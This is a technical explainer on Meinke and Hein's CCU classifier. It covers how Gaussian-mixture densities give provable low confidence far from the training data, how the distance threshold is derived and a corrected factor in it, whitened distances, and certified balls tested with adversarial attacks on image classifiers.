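Much better models of images existed when Meinke and Hein designed CCU. Normalizing flows turn Gaussian noise into images through a chain of invertible functions. Variational autoencoders compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train an image generator against a second network that tries to distinguish its output from real images. Meinke and Hein rejected all three because none offers a direct way to control the density far from the data. They also cited the finding that deep generative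 models can give unrelated images high densities.

Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019) studied how flows behave far from the data. In *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, they proved that a Lipschitz function (one with bounded slope) turns a source distribution into one with similar tails. They concluded that several popular flows, including Real-NVP and Glow, could produce only Gaussian tails as originally implemented. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) restates the theorem and notes that networks made of linear layers and standard activations such as ReLU have bounded slope.

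This kind of knowledge is not enough for CCU, because confidence far from the data depends on which of the two densities falls faster. In the reversed example, both Gaussians have light tails, yet the classifier still approaches certainty. A proof therefore needs an upper bound on the in-distribution density and a lower bound on the out-distribution density at the same distant point. With Gaussian mixtures, both bounds follow directly from the centres, widths and weights.

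The drawback is that Gaussian mixtures fit images poorly. *Image Modeling with Deep Convolutional Gaussian Mixture Models* (2021) acknowledges that images usually do not follow a Gaussian mixture precisely, so any such model is approximate. It compares an ordinary mixture to a neural network with a single hidden layer, which lacks the layered structure that lets convolutional networks build up shapes from edges. CCU's mixtures are even simpler. Each has 100 Gaussians, so for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each Gaussian covers 500 images on average. It has only a centre, which is roughly an average image, and a single width. (The Gaussians are round only in the whitened distance, which rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it.) Such a model can separate photographs from static, but it captures little that would distinguish a dog from a chimpanzee.

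Meinke and Hein hoped that someone would find more powerful generative models whose behaviour far from the data can also be guaranteed.

### What training maximizes

The network and the two mixtures together assign a probability to every combination of an image and a label. Meinke and Hein can therefore fit all three by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. The logarithm of the joint probability splits into two parts, $\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$, where

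$$p(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{in})+\lambda\,p(x\mid\text{out})}{1+\lambda}$$

is the density of inputs from both sources combined. With $n$ labelled images $(x_i,y_i)$ and $m$ unrelated images $z_j$, training maximizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j}\frac1K\sum_{k}\log p(k\mid z_j)+\frac1n\sum_i\log p(x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_j\log p(z_j)$$

The first term is high when the classifier gives labelled images their correct class. The second term is for unrelated images, which have no labels, so it averages over all $K$ classes. This gives the same result in expectation as drawing a label for each image at random, but with less noise. The second term is highest when the classifier splits its confidence evenly. The last two terms fit the mixtures to the images.

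The first two terms use only the blended probabilities, so they also affect the mixtures. For a labelled image, training raises the density ratio if the network gives the correct class a probability above $1/K$, because a higher ratio then improves the blend. If the probability is below $1/K$, the uniform guess is better than the network's answer, so training lowers the ratio.

### The unrelated images

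Meinke and Hein modelled the out-distribution on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the web, as a stand-in for all possible images. They also considered a model that assumes nothing and gives every possible image the same density, so that the density ratio would depend only on the in-distribution density. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) later showed that ranking images by their exact in-distribution density gives the same order as an ideal classifier for telling in-distribution images from uniform noise. This ranking detects little because such a classifier need not be good at telling in-distribution images from other photographs.

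A broad collection of web images inevitably includes some cats and dogs, which limits how confident the classifier should be. Suppose 1% of the collection followed the in-distribution exactly. The true out-distribution density would then be at least 1% of the in-distribution density everywhere, so the true ratio of in-distribution to out-distribution density could never exceed 100. With ten classes and $\lambda=1$, that caps confidence at 99.1%.

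MIT withdrew the image collection used in these experiments because it contained derogatory categories and offensive pictures, and urged researchers to delete their copies (The Next Web, 2020). The experiments should therefore not be repeated with the same images. Meinke and colleagues switched to OpenImages for the main ProoD experiments.

### Training step by step

Meinke and Hein first train the in-distribution mixture. They crop the training images at random, and for the CIFAR datasets also mirror some of them, then fit 100 equally weighted Gaussians by expectation-maximization. This standard algorithm alternates between computing how well each Gaussian accounts for each image compared with the other Gaussians and using these shares as weights to recompute every centre and width. They initialize the out-distribution mixture, which also has 100 centres, using 20,000 of the Tiny Images.

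The network and both mixtures then train together for 100 passes through the labelled data. Each batch contains 128 labelled images and 128 Tiny Images, matching $\lambda=1$. For CIFAR-10, training uses about 5 million Tiny Images, or 6% of the collection, so the classifier is unlikely to memorize them.

All the out-distribution Gaussians are wider than the in-distribution ones at the start, but nothing in the objective keeps them that way. Meinke and Hein therefore apply a rule at every gradient step:

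$$\theta_l\ \leftarrow\ \max\bigl(\theta_l,\ 2\max_k\sigma_k\bigr)$$

If the widest in-distribution Gaussian has width 1.5, for example, every out-distribution Gaussian narrower than 3 gets a width of 3. One broad in-distribution Gaussian can widen all 100 out-distribution Gaussians, whether or not the larger width fits the Tiny Images. The limit of $1/K$ would still hold with a factor barely above 1, but confidence would fall only at a much greater distance, as happened when the toy classifier's outer width shrank from 3 to 1.01.

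Meinke and Hein train the mixtures at a learning rate of 0.00001, while the network starts at 0.1 on every dataset except MNIST. They chose the low rate because the density terms and the classification terms differ greatly in size. By a rough calculation, a Gaussian of width 1 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image has an average log density of about −4,360 over its own samples, whereas the log probability of a uniform guess among ten classes is −2.3.

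They also found it crucial to exempt the mixtures from weight decay, a common technique that pulls all parameters slightly towards zero at each step. This discourages large weights in a network, but it would pull a mixture's centres away from the images they represent.

(The published formula for the Gaussians' normalizing constants raises one factor, the determinant of the rescaling matrix, to the wrong power. Since the same factor appears in both densities, it cancels in the ratio.)

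### Comparison with outlier exposure

The first two terms of CCU's objective closely resemble outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Replacing the blended probabilities in CCU's objective with the network's own and dropping the two density terms gives exactly their objective, with their weight on the outliers in place of $\lambda$. They set this weight to 0.5 for images so that accuracy would hardly suffer. In CCU's terms, that corresponds to expecting one unrelated image for every two legitimate ones. Like CCU, they used the Tiny Images for the CIFAR datasets, after removing the pictures that appear in CIFAR.

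The connection goes deeper than the objective. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the best possible solution to outlier exposure is the CCU formula itself. At a given input $x$, class $y$ enters the expected objective with a weight of $p(x\mid\text{in})\,p(y\mid x,\text{in})$ from the labelled images and $\lambda\,p(x\mid\text{out})/K$ from the outliers. A weighted sum of log probabilities is highest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights. Dividing the weights by their total gives

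$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{in})\,p(y\mid x,\text{in})+\lambda\,p(x\mid\text{out})/K}{p(x\mid\text{in})+\lambda\,p(x\mid\text{out})}$$

which is the CCU formula with true probabilities in place of estimated ones.

So a network trained by outlier exposure already approximates the blend without a density model, but only where there are training images, either in-distribution or outliers. Elsewhere, the objective doesn't constrain the network, and a ReLU network still approaches certainty far from the data. CCU computes the blend explicitly, so the formula applies everywhere, though with crude densities. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that their result describes an ideal solution, which actual training can approach infinitely slowly.

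Including the blend in training changes what the network learns from outliers. Suppose the network gives a Tiny Image a 99% probability of being a frog and splits the rest over nine other classes. Under outlier exposure, the loss on this image is 3.82 above its minimum. Under CCU with $\lambda=1$, it is 0.44 above the minimum if the density ratio is 1, and 0.0004 if the ratio is 0.01. When the mixtures give a low ratio, the network has almost nothing to correct, so training on outliers mainly changes its predictions for those that the mixtures mistake for legitimate images.

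Those are the outliers that resemble the training photographs, so near the data CCU relies on the same learned, unproven behaviour as outlier exposure. Meinke and colleagues left CCU out of their comparisons because earlier tests had shown no benefit over outlier exposure except on inputs very far from the in-distribution data, such as uniform noise.

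## How far an input must be

The proof of Meinke and Hein's distance guarantee for CCU uses little more than the triangle inequality and a quadratic equation. Working through it shows why the threshold distance is large for images and that the published formula underestimates it.

Distances in this section are CCU's whitened distances, but the algebra would be the same for ordinary ones.

### How small the density ratio must be

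The upper limit on CCU's confidence from the previous section depends only on the density ratio $q$, and a straight line bounds it in turn:

$$\text{confidence}\ \le\ \frac{q+\lambda/K}{q+\lambda}\ \le\ \frac1K\left(1+\frac{K-1}{\lambda}\,q\right)$$

The middle expression is a curve in $q$ that bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at $q=0$, which is the expression on the right. The tangent approximates the curve well only when $q$ is small. With ten classes and $\lambda=1$, the curve gives 10.99% at $q=1/90$ and the tangent gives 11%. At $q=1$, the curve gives 55% and the tangent gives 100%.

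Let $\varepsilon$ be the excess over $1/K$ that one is willing to allow, as a fraction of $1/K$. (In the theorem for radial basis function networks, $\varepsilon$ was an absolute margin.) With ten classes, $\varepsilon=0.1$ means a confidence of at most 11%. The inequality guarantees this whenever

$$q\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon\lambda}{K-1}$$

which is $1/90$ for $\lambda=1$. It remains to find how far away an input must be for the ratio to fall this low.

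### From the density ratio to a distance

The density ratio at an input $x$ is a fraction with one sum of Gaussians above another:

$$q(x)=\frac{\sum_k \alpha_k \exp\bigl(-\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_k^2\bigr)}{\sum_l \beta_l \exp\bigl(-\lVert x-\nu_l\rVert^2/2\theta_l^2\bigr)}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the centres and widths of the in-distribution Gaussians, and $\nu_l$ and $\theta_l$ are those of the out-distribution Gaussians. The numbers $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_l$ are the heights of the Gaussians at their centres, including their weights in the mixture.

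The first step replaces each sum with a single Gaussian. In the numerator, the exponential is largest for the Gaussian whose centre $\mu$ is nearest to $x$ in units of its width $\sigma$. The numerator is therefore at most that exponential times the total height $A=\sum_k\alpha_k$. The denominator is at least as large as each of its terms, so the proof keeps only the largest term, which has centre $\nu$, width $\theta$ and height $\beta$.

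The two remaining Gaussians have different centres. Let $D$ be the distance from $x$ to $\mu$, and let $s$ be the distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$. By the triangle inequality, $x$ is at most $D+s$ from $\nu$. Therefore

$$q(x)\ \le\ \frac{A}{\beta}\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{(D+s)^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

Taking logarithms turns the requirement on $q$ into a quadratic inequality for $D$. With the abbreviations

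$$\Delta=\frac{\theta^2}{\sigma^2}-1,\qquad L=\ln\left(\frac{K-1}{\varepsilon\lambda}\cdot\frac{A}{\beta}\right)$$

it becomes

$$\Delta D^2-2sD-s^2\ \ge\ 2\theta^2L$$

The out-distribution Gaussian is wider, so $\Delta$ is positive and the inequality holds for every large enough $D$. The usual formula for a quadratic gives the exact point where it starts to hold:

$$D\ \ge\ \frac{s}{\Delta}+\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}+\frac{s^2}{\Delta}+\frac{2\theta^2L}{\Delta}}$$

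The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so splitting the root into three parts gives a simpler condition that is slightly stricter than necessary.

So far, $D$ is the distance to the centre of a Gaussian, whereas the theorem is about the distance to the training data. If $x_i$ is the training point nearest to $x$, a second use of the triangle inequality shows that $D$ is at least $\lVert x-x_i\rVert-\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert$. Confidence is therefore at most $(1+\varepsilon)/K$ if

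$$\lVert x-x_i\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert x_i-\mu\rVert+s\left(\frac2\Delta+\frac1{\sqrt\Delta}\right)+\theta\sqrt{\frac{2}{\Delta}}\,\sqrt{L}$$

The first term on the right is there because the training points are not at the centres of the Gaussians. An input could be far from its nearest training point and still be close to $\mu$ if that training point is far from $\mu$.

The second term accounts for the two Gaussians having different centres. In the worst case, $\nu$ is on the opposite side of $\mu$ from the input, so the out-distribution density at the input is lower than it would be with a shared centre. The term is $1.24\,s$ if the out-distribution Gaussian is twice as wide as the in-distribution one ($\Delta=3$), but about $107\,s$ if it is only 1% wider. During training, Meinke and Hein keep every out-distribution Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest in-distribution one, which limits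 this term to $1.24\,s$.

The last term is there because a narrow Gaussian is taller at its centre than a wide one. The input has to be far enough away for the narrow Gaussian's faster decay to cancel this extra height. For images, the first and last terms are large even if the two centres coincide.

### A missing factor of √2

Meinke and Hein give the last term as $\theta/\sqrt\Delta\cdot\sqrt L$, but it should be $\theta/\sqrt\Delta\cdot\sqrt{2L}$. The quadratic in their proof has leading coefficient $a=\tfrac12(1/\sigma^2-1/\theta^2)$, so $1/a=2\theta^2/\Delta$, and their final formula omits this factor of 2.

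A two-dimensional example confirms this. It has one training point, with both Gaussians centred on it, widths $\sigma=1$ and $\theta=2$, ten classes, $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The first two terms are zero. The in-distribution Gaussian's peak is four times as high as the other's, so $L=\ln(90\times4)=5.89$. The printed formula gives a threshold of 2.80, beyond which confidence should be at most 11%. But at that distance the density ratio is $4e^{-0.375\times7.85}=0.21$, and if the network gives one class probability 1, the combined model's confidence is 25.7%. With the missing factor restored, the threshold is 3.96, where the density ratio is $1/90$ as required.

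So the theorem is false as printed, because the distance it gives is too short. Its other conclusion, that confidence tends to $1/K$ as an input moves away from all the training data, still holds, because multiplying one term by $\sqrt2$ leaves the threshold finite. The error also doesn't affect the ball certificates, which Meinke and Hein compute from a separate bound on the density ratio.

Meinke and Hein last revised the paper in February 2020, and neither its revision history nor its conference page lists a correction. The paper also has smaller errors. One statement of the theorem inverts the fraction inside the logarithm, which puts a negative number under the square root for small $\varepsilon$, though the appendix has it right. The theorem also selects the smallest out-distribution term where the proof uses the largest. This only makes the distance longer, because the sum in the denominator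 is at least as large as any of its terms.

### Two Gaussians with one centre

The general formula has too many constants to show how large the threshold is in practice. It becomes much simpler if each mixture is a single Gaussian and both have the same centre, a case for which the previous section gave the density ratio. With $r=\theta/\sigma$ and $d$ input dimensions, setting that ratio equal to $\varepsilon\lambda/(K-1)$ and solving for the distance $D$ from the centre gives

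$$D^2=\frac{2\sigma^2}{1-1/r^2}\left[d\ln r+\ln\frac{K-1}{\varepsilon\lambda}\right]$$

The derivation does not need the triangle inequality, so apart from replacing the curve with its tangent, it gives the exact distance at which the limit on confidence reaches $(1+\varepsilon)/K$. The table uses $r=2$, ten classes, $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Its third column gives $\sigma\sqrt d$, the typical distance of an in-distribution sample from the centre.

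| Dimensions | Example of such an input | Typical sample | Threshold for 11% | Threshold ÷ typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Point in the plane | 1.4σ | 3.96σ | 2.80 |
| 100 | 10-by-10 grey patch | 10σ | 14.0σ | 1.40 |
| 784 | MNIST digit | 28σ | 38.2σ | 1.37 |
| 3,072 | CIFAR image | 55.4σ | 75.4σ | 1.36 |
| 150,528 | 224-by-224 colour photograph | 388σ | 527σ | 1.36 |

Without the missing factor, the formula gives a distance of 53.3σ for a CIFAR image, which is too small. A typical sample is farther from the centre than that, so the classifier would have to be almost completely undecided about most of its training data. The density ratio at 53.3σ is actually about $10^{461}$, and the confidence there is just the network's own confidence.

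### Why the threshold grows with dimension

A distance of 75.4σ sounds enormous because people are used to Gaussians in one or two dimensions. *Ordered Diffusion Kernels* (2026) makes this point about 3σ, which seems far from the mean in low dimensions. In two dimensions, 98.9% of samples are within 3σ of the mean, but practically none are in 3,072 dimensions.

A sample's squared distance from the centre averages $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, so in $d$ dimensions the distance is about $\sigma\sqrt d$. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that for $\sigma=1$ the average distance differs from $\sqrt d$ by at most $1/\sqrt d$. He also drew 100 random points in a million dimensions and found an average distance of 1,000.03. The standard deviation of the distance hardly changes with dimension. *SunBURST* (2026) gives it as about $0.71\sigma$, so nearly all samples lie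 in a thin shell.

The threshold grows at the same rate for a related reason. A Gaussian that is twice as wide in each of 3,072 directions spreads its probability over a volume $2^{3072}$ times as large, so its density at the centre is lower by that factor, about $10^{925}$. An input must be far enough from the centre for the narrow Gaussian's faster decay to cancel this difference. The logarithm of the factor is proportional to $d$, and the logarithm of the density falls with the square of the distance, so the distance must grow like $\sqrt d$. The distance that Hein and colleagues proved for radial basis function networks contains no such factor, because the bumps in those networks are not probability densities and their heights need not depend on their widths.

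For $r=2$, as the number of dimensions grows, the threshold approaches 1.36 times the distance of a typical sample from the centre. The root-mean-square deviation per coordinate is 1σ for a typical sample and 1.36σ for an input at the threshold. A deviation of 1.36σ in one coordinate would be unremarkable, but an average deviation this large across all 3,072 coordinates is very improbable.

Samples from the wider Gaussian are typically 110.9σ from the centre, twice as far as samples from the narrow one. The threshold falls between these two distances, 20σ from one and 35σ from the other. If images were samples from these two Gaussians, CCU would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

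The theorem gives no guarantee inside the threshold, even where there are no data. *SCOPED* (2025) points out that the density of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highest at its mean, although almost all samples are in the shell. In the example, an input at the centre has a density ratio of $10^{925}$, so the network's answer gets full weight even though no training image resembles that input.

### A sharp edge

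In two dimensions, the limit on confidence declines gradually, from 82% at the centre to 11% at 3.96σ. In 3,072 dimensions, the limit is 99.9% at 75.23σ, 55% at 75.35σ and 11% at 75.43σ. Nearly all of this decline happens within 0.2σ, which is less than a third of the spread in the samples' distances from the centre.

Confidence drops over a narrow range of distances because $\ln q$ depends on the square of the distance, so it falls faster farther out. Near the threshold, moving one more σ away divides the density ratio by over $10^{24}$, but a change by a factor of about 8,000 is enough to take confidence from 99% to 11%. The width of this range shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, so for images the combined model changes almost abruptly from the network's prediction to the uniform guess.

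A switch is a problem when the densities are wrong. In the example with two Gaussians, typical samples are 20σ inside the edge, or about 28 times the spread of their distances, so no test image should fall outside it. On real photographs, Meinke and Hein found that 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had a confidence below 11%, with a minimum of 10.01%. An ordinary network rarely has such low confidence on a test image, so the density ratio is probably responsible. No MNIST test image had a confidence below 33%. The Gaussian example shows how the formula behaves in many dimensions, but real photographs are not so cleanly separated from the actual edge.

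### What moves the threshold

In the CIFAR-sized example, most settings barely affect the threshold. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to one millionth, which lowers confidence from 11% to 10.00001%, raises the threshold from 75.43σ to 75.64σ. Increasing the number of classes from 10 to 1,000 adds 0.08σ. In the plane, the same change in $\varepsilon$ raises the threshold from 3.96σ to 6.81σ.

The prior odds $\lambda$ have just as little effect on the threshold. Expecting 1,000 unrelated inputs for every legitimate one, instead of one, moves it inward by only 0.12σ. $K$, $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ all appear inside a logarithm that is added to $d\ln r$. For $d=3{,}072$ and $r=2$, $d\ln r$ is 2,129, while the logarithm is 4.5.

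The ratio of the widths matters much more:

| Width ratio $r$ | Threshold, 2 dimensions | Threshold, 3,072 dimensions | Extra distance per unit of $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 21.4σ | 59.7σ | 107 |
| 1.1 | 7.4σ | 58.5σ | 11.7 |
| 2 | 3.96σ | 75.4σ | 1.24 |
| 4 | 3.94σ | 95.4σ | 0.39 |

A ratio close to 1 pushes the threshold far out in two dimensions, as it did for the toy classifier in the first section, but brings it closer in 3,072 dimensions. Widening the out-distribution Gaussian makes its density decay more slowly, which brings the threshold closer, but also lowers the density at the centre, which pushes the threshold out. The second effect grows with the number of dimensions and is the larger of the two for images.

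With a ratio just above 1, any distance between the two centres adds a great deal to the guaranteed threshold, as the last column shows. The two Gaussians are also almost identical, so their densities can't be used to tell their samples apart. With $r=1.01$, an in-distribution sample at the typical distance of 55.4σ has a density ratio of only 1.35, which limits its confidence to 62%. Doubling the width avoids both problems but moves the threshold about 16σ farther out.

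The last column also shows how much the simplification at the end of the proof raises the threshold. With $r=2$ and centres 10σ apart, splitting the square root gives a threshold of 87.9σ from $\mu$, whereas solving the quadratic exactly gives 79.1σ. A computer can evaluate either, so there is no practical reason to use the looser threshold.

### Distance to the nearest training point

The 75.4σ in the example is a distance from the centre. The theorem adds the distance from the centre to the nearest training point, which is about 55.4σ because the training points, like other samples, lie in the shell. The total is about 131σ.

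For comparison, two typical samples are about 78σ apart. University of Edinburgh's *Lecture 4* (2019) explains that two random samples lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre, so by Pythagoras the distance between them is $\sqrt{d+d}$ times σ. A legitimate new image is therefore about 78σ from a typical training image, and the theorem applies only to inputs about 1.7 times that distance from even the closest one. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* (2023), a dissertation that covers a method matching CCU's description, describes the guarantee as low confidence on data "very far away".

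The theorem doesn't apply until an input is 131σ from the centre, which is much farther than necessary. The triangle inequality allows for the nearest training point being on the opposite side of the centre from the input, but when the training data surround the centre, some of them are always closer than that. An input 75.4σ from the centre in a random direction lies nearly perpendicular to the directions of most training points, so it is about 94σ from them, and its confidence is down to 11%.

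Because of this slack, the printed formula is safe in the same example despite the missing factor. It requires a distance of 109σ from the nearest training point, and confidence has already fallen at 94σ. The one-point example in the plane shows that the printed formula isn't safe in general.

### One radius for all inputs

The theorem's threshold varies from input to input, because the nearest training point, the dominant in-distribution Gaussian and the dominant out-distribution Gaussian all depend on the input. To claim that every input more than $R$ from the training data gets at most 11% confidence, one needs a value of $R$ that works for all inputs.

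One way to find how far an input must be is to compute the right-hand side of the corrected formula for every combination of training point and Gaussians and take the largest result. Because there are finitely many combinations, a largest result exists and the limit holds in every direction at once.

That radius can be much larger than necessary, partly because the proof uses the total height $A$ of all the in-distribution Gaussians. In many dimensions, the narrowest Gaussian is by far the tallest and contributes most of $A$, even though its density is negligible far from the centre. Suppose the in-distribution model is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same centre and widths σ and σ/2, and the out-distribution model is a Gaussian of width 2σ. In 3,072 dimensions, the confidence limit still falls to 11% at about 75.4σ from the centre, but the theorem's threshold rises to 106.6σ.

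Treating each Gaussian separately avoids this. If there are $n$ in-distribution Gaussians, it is enough that each contributes at most an $n$-th of the allowed density ratio. For the $k$-th in-distribution and the $l$-th out-distribution Gaussian, let $\Delta_{kl}=\theta_l^2/\sigma_k^2-1$ and

$$T_{kl}=\lVert\mu_k-\nu_l\rVert\left(\frac{2}{\Delta_{kl}}+\frac1{\sqrt{\Delta_{kl}}}\right)+\theta_l\sqrt{\frac{2}{\Delta_{kl}}\ln\left(\frac{K-1}{\varepsilon\lambda}\cdot\frac{n\,\alpha_k}{\beta_l}\right)}$$

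(If the logarithm is negative, the last term counts as zero.) Any out-distribution Gaussian wider than the $k$-th in-distribution one gives a valid bound, so one can choose the one with the smallest $T_{kl}$. Call that smallest value $T_k$. The same freedom applies to the training points. An input that is at least $R$ from all of them is at least $R$ from whichever one is closest to $\mu_k$. The radius

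$$R=\max_k\left[\,\min_i\lVert x_i-\mu_k\rVert+T_k\right]$$

therefore works for every input. With CCU's 100 Gaussians in each mixture and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, computing it takes five million distances between images and centres, and 10,000 pairs of Gaussians. Dividing the allowance among 100 Gaussians costs very little, since it adds $\ln100=4.6$ to the logarithm, or 0.08σ in the CIFAR-sized example.

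The condition can also be stated without the training points. Confidence is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/K$ at every input whose distance from each centre $\mu_k$ is at least $T_k$. This region contains everything beyond $R$ and usually much more, because the thresholds $T_k$ don't include the extra 55σ for the distance between the centres and the data. Checking whether an input is in the region requires computing 100 distances instead of 50,000.

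## Which images the guarantee covers

CCU measures every threshold in whitened units, so whether an image lies beyond one depends on how the classifier converts pixel differences into those units. The conversion puts pixel noise extremely far from the training data, but it can place a photograph of an unfamiliar object among the training images.

### The whitened distance

The ordinary distance between two images treats all differences alike, whether they concern the overall brightness or a fine speckle. Meinke and Hein replace it with

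$$d(x,y)=\bigl\lVert C^{-1/2}(x-y)\bigr\rVert$$

where $C$ is, apart from one adjustment, the covariance matrix of the training images. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in image space, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the training images along its direction. A step of length $t$ along a direction with variance $v$ has a whitened length of $t/\sqrt v$, so the unit in each direction is one standard deviation of the training data.

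For example, suppose the values of two neighbouring grey pixels each have a standard deviation of 0.25 across many photographs, and their correlation is 0.98. The variance is then 0.124 along the direction in which both pixels change equally, and 0.00125 along the direction in which they change by opposite amounts. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 gives a whitened distance of 0.4. Brightening one by 0.1 and darkening the other by 0.1 gives 4.0, although the ordinary distance is the same.

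In whole photographs, the directions with the most variance are broad patterns such as overall brightness, and those with the least are fine checkerboards. Some directions may have no variance. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are black in nearly every image. The formula would divide by zero in such directions, so Meinke and Hein raise every eigenvalue below one millionth of the largest to that threshold. Since distances depend on the square roots of eigenvalues, a step in the direction with the least variance can count up to 1,000 times as much as an equal step in the direction with the most.

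Suppose that, for CIFAR-sized images, the largest eigenvalue is 50 and corresponds to overall brightness, and that 500 of the 3,072 directions have eigenvalues at the floor of 0.00005. The table gives distances from a uniform mid-grey image.

| Image | Ordinary distance | Whitened distance |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely white | 27.7 | 3.9 |
| Uniform noise | 16.0 | over 900 |

The noise is closer than the white image to grey in ordinary distance, but more than 200 times as far from it in whitened distance. Training images have a root-mean-square whitened distance of at most $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ from their average, because each direction contributes a mean square of at most 1.

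The covariance matrix records how pixels vary together, not what the picture shows. A photograph of a chimpanzee is smooth in the same way as a photograph of a dog, so there is no reason to expect its distance to be much more than 55. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also both come from the Tiny Images collection.

### A certificate for a whole ball

CCU's ball certificate covers all inputs within a whitened distance $R$ of an input $x_0$. As in the distance guarantee, it is enough to limit the density ratio, and the triangle inequality does most of the work. No point in the ball is closer to an in-distribution centre $\mu_k$ than $d(x_0,\mu_k)-R$, or than zero if the ball contains the centre. No point is farther from an out-distribution centre $\nu_l$ than $d(x_0,\nu_l)+R$. Using the closest possible distance for every Gaussian in the numerator and the farthest for every one in the denominator gives

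$$b(R)=\frac{\sum_k\alpha_k\exp\bigl(-\max\{d(x_0,\mu_k)-R,\,0\}^2/2\sigma_k^2\bigr)}{\sum_l\beta_l\exp\bigl(-(d(x_0,\nu_l)+R)^2/2\theta_l^2\bigr)}$$

The density ratio is at most $b(R)$ throughout the ball, so confidence there is at most $(b(R)+\lambda/K)/(b(R)+\lambda)$.

In practice one fixes the confidence and looks for the largest radius. For a limit of $c/K$, the radius has to satisfy

$$b(R)=\lambda\,\frac{c-1}{K-c}$$

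With $c=1.1$, ten classes and $\lambda=1$, the right-hand side is 0.0112. No formula gives $R$ directly, but $b(R)$ increases with $R$, so bisection can find it by repeatedly testing a radius and halving the interval according to whether the bound is too high. This requires the bound to be low enough at $R=0$, which it was for every noise image that Meinke and Hein tried.

In the previous section's example, the two Gaussians share a centre and have widths 1 and 2. For a noise image 900 units from that centre, bisection tries radii of 450 (too large), 225 (small enough), 337.5 (too large) and so on, and settles on 297.6. Confidence exceeds 11% only within 75.4 units of the centre, so a ball of radius 824 around the image would still be safe. The certified radius is much smaller because the bound assumes that the input can move towards the in-distribution centre and away from the out-distribution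 centre at once, which is impossible when the two coincide. Meinke and Hein likewise say that their bound is tight only for very specific arrangements of the centres.

Even a ball with a radius of 297.6 units is large. In pixel space it is an ellipsoid, short in the directions of fine patterns and very long in those of broad ones. Adding the entire difference between a typical photograph and the average training image to the noise would move the noise by only about 55 units. The certificate therefore covers images that look quite different from the one at the centre, as long as they keep most of its speckle.

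### Searching the certified balls

Meinke and Hein used these balls to test other classifiers. For each of five datasets, they drew 200 uniform noise images and found the largest ball around each image in which CCU's confidence provably stays below $1.1/K$. They then searched the balls for inputs on which the other classifiers were confident.

One competitor, ACET, which Hein and colleagues had proposed along with their theorem on ReLU networks, already includes such a search in its training. At each step it takes an unrelated image $z$, searches for the image $u$ near it with the highest confidence, and trains the network to lower its confidence there. The objective to minimize is

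$$-\frac1n\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+\mathbb E_z\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert_\infty\le0.3}\ \log\max_k p(k\mid u)\Bigr]$$

The condition under the maximum allows every pixel value to change by up to 0.3. The original experiments used smoothed noise for $z$. Training on the noise images alone lowered a CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on noise to 10.0%, but searching around each image for higher confidence raised it to 98.5%. With ACET, the search raised it only to 11.2%.

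For their own comparison, Meinke and Hein trained ACET on Tiny Images instead of noise, because the other methods that needed unrelated images used that collection. They attacked each classifier by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises confidence fastest and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball or the range of valid pixel values. Each attack ran for 500 steps from each of 50 random starting points. An attack counted as successful if it raised the confidence above the classifier's median on ordinary test images. The table gives the success rates. FashionMNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing.

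| Training data | Plain network | Outlier exposure | ACET | ACET trained on noise | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN | 100% | 100% | 3.0% | 95.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 96.5% | 0% |

The zeros for CCU follow from its guarantee. CCU provably has low confidence throughout the balls, so an attack could succeed there only if the median confidence on test images were below the certified limit. The other columns are more informative. An average of five networks also failed on every noise image in all five datasets, although uniform noise should be very easy to reject.

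ACET, which offers no proof, did nearly as well as CCU, but its success depended on the images used in training. The version trained on noise did far worse against attacks that start from noise. Meinke and Hein's explanation is that this version had learned low confidence on cubes, in which every pixel value may change by 0.3, while the whitened balls are large ellipsoids that barely overlap with those cubes. Resistance under one measure of distance did not carry over to another, and CCU later had the same problem.

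(Other tests had also exposed gaps in ACET. When Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise and clipped it back to valid values, their ACET network for house numbers was more than 95% confident on half of the resulting images.)

A certificate that covered legitimate inputs would be harmful, so Meinke and Hein checked whether any training or test image lay in one of the 200 certified balls. None did, but CCU can still have low confidence on legitimate images outside those balls. On CIFAR-10, its confidence was below 11% for 529 test images, or 5.29% of the test set. The share was 0.08% for SVHN and zero for the two grey datasets. For CIFAR-100, where the corresponding limit is 1.1%, it was 1.30%.

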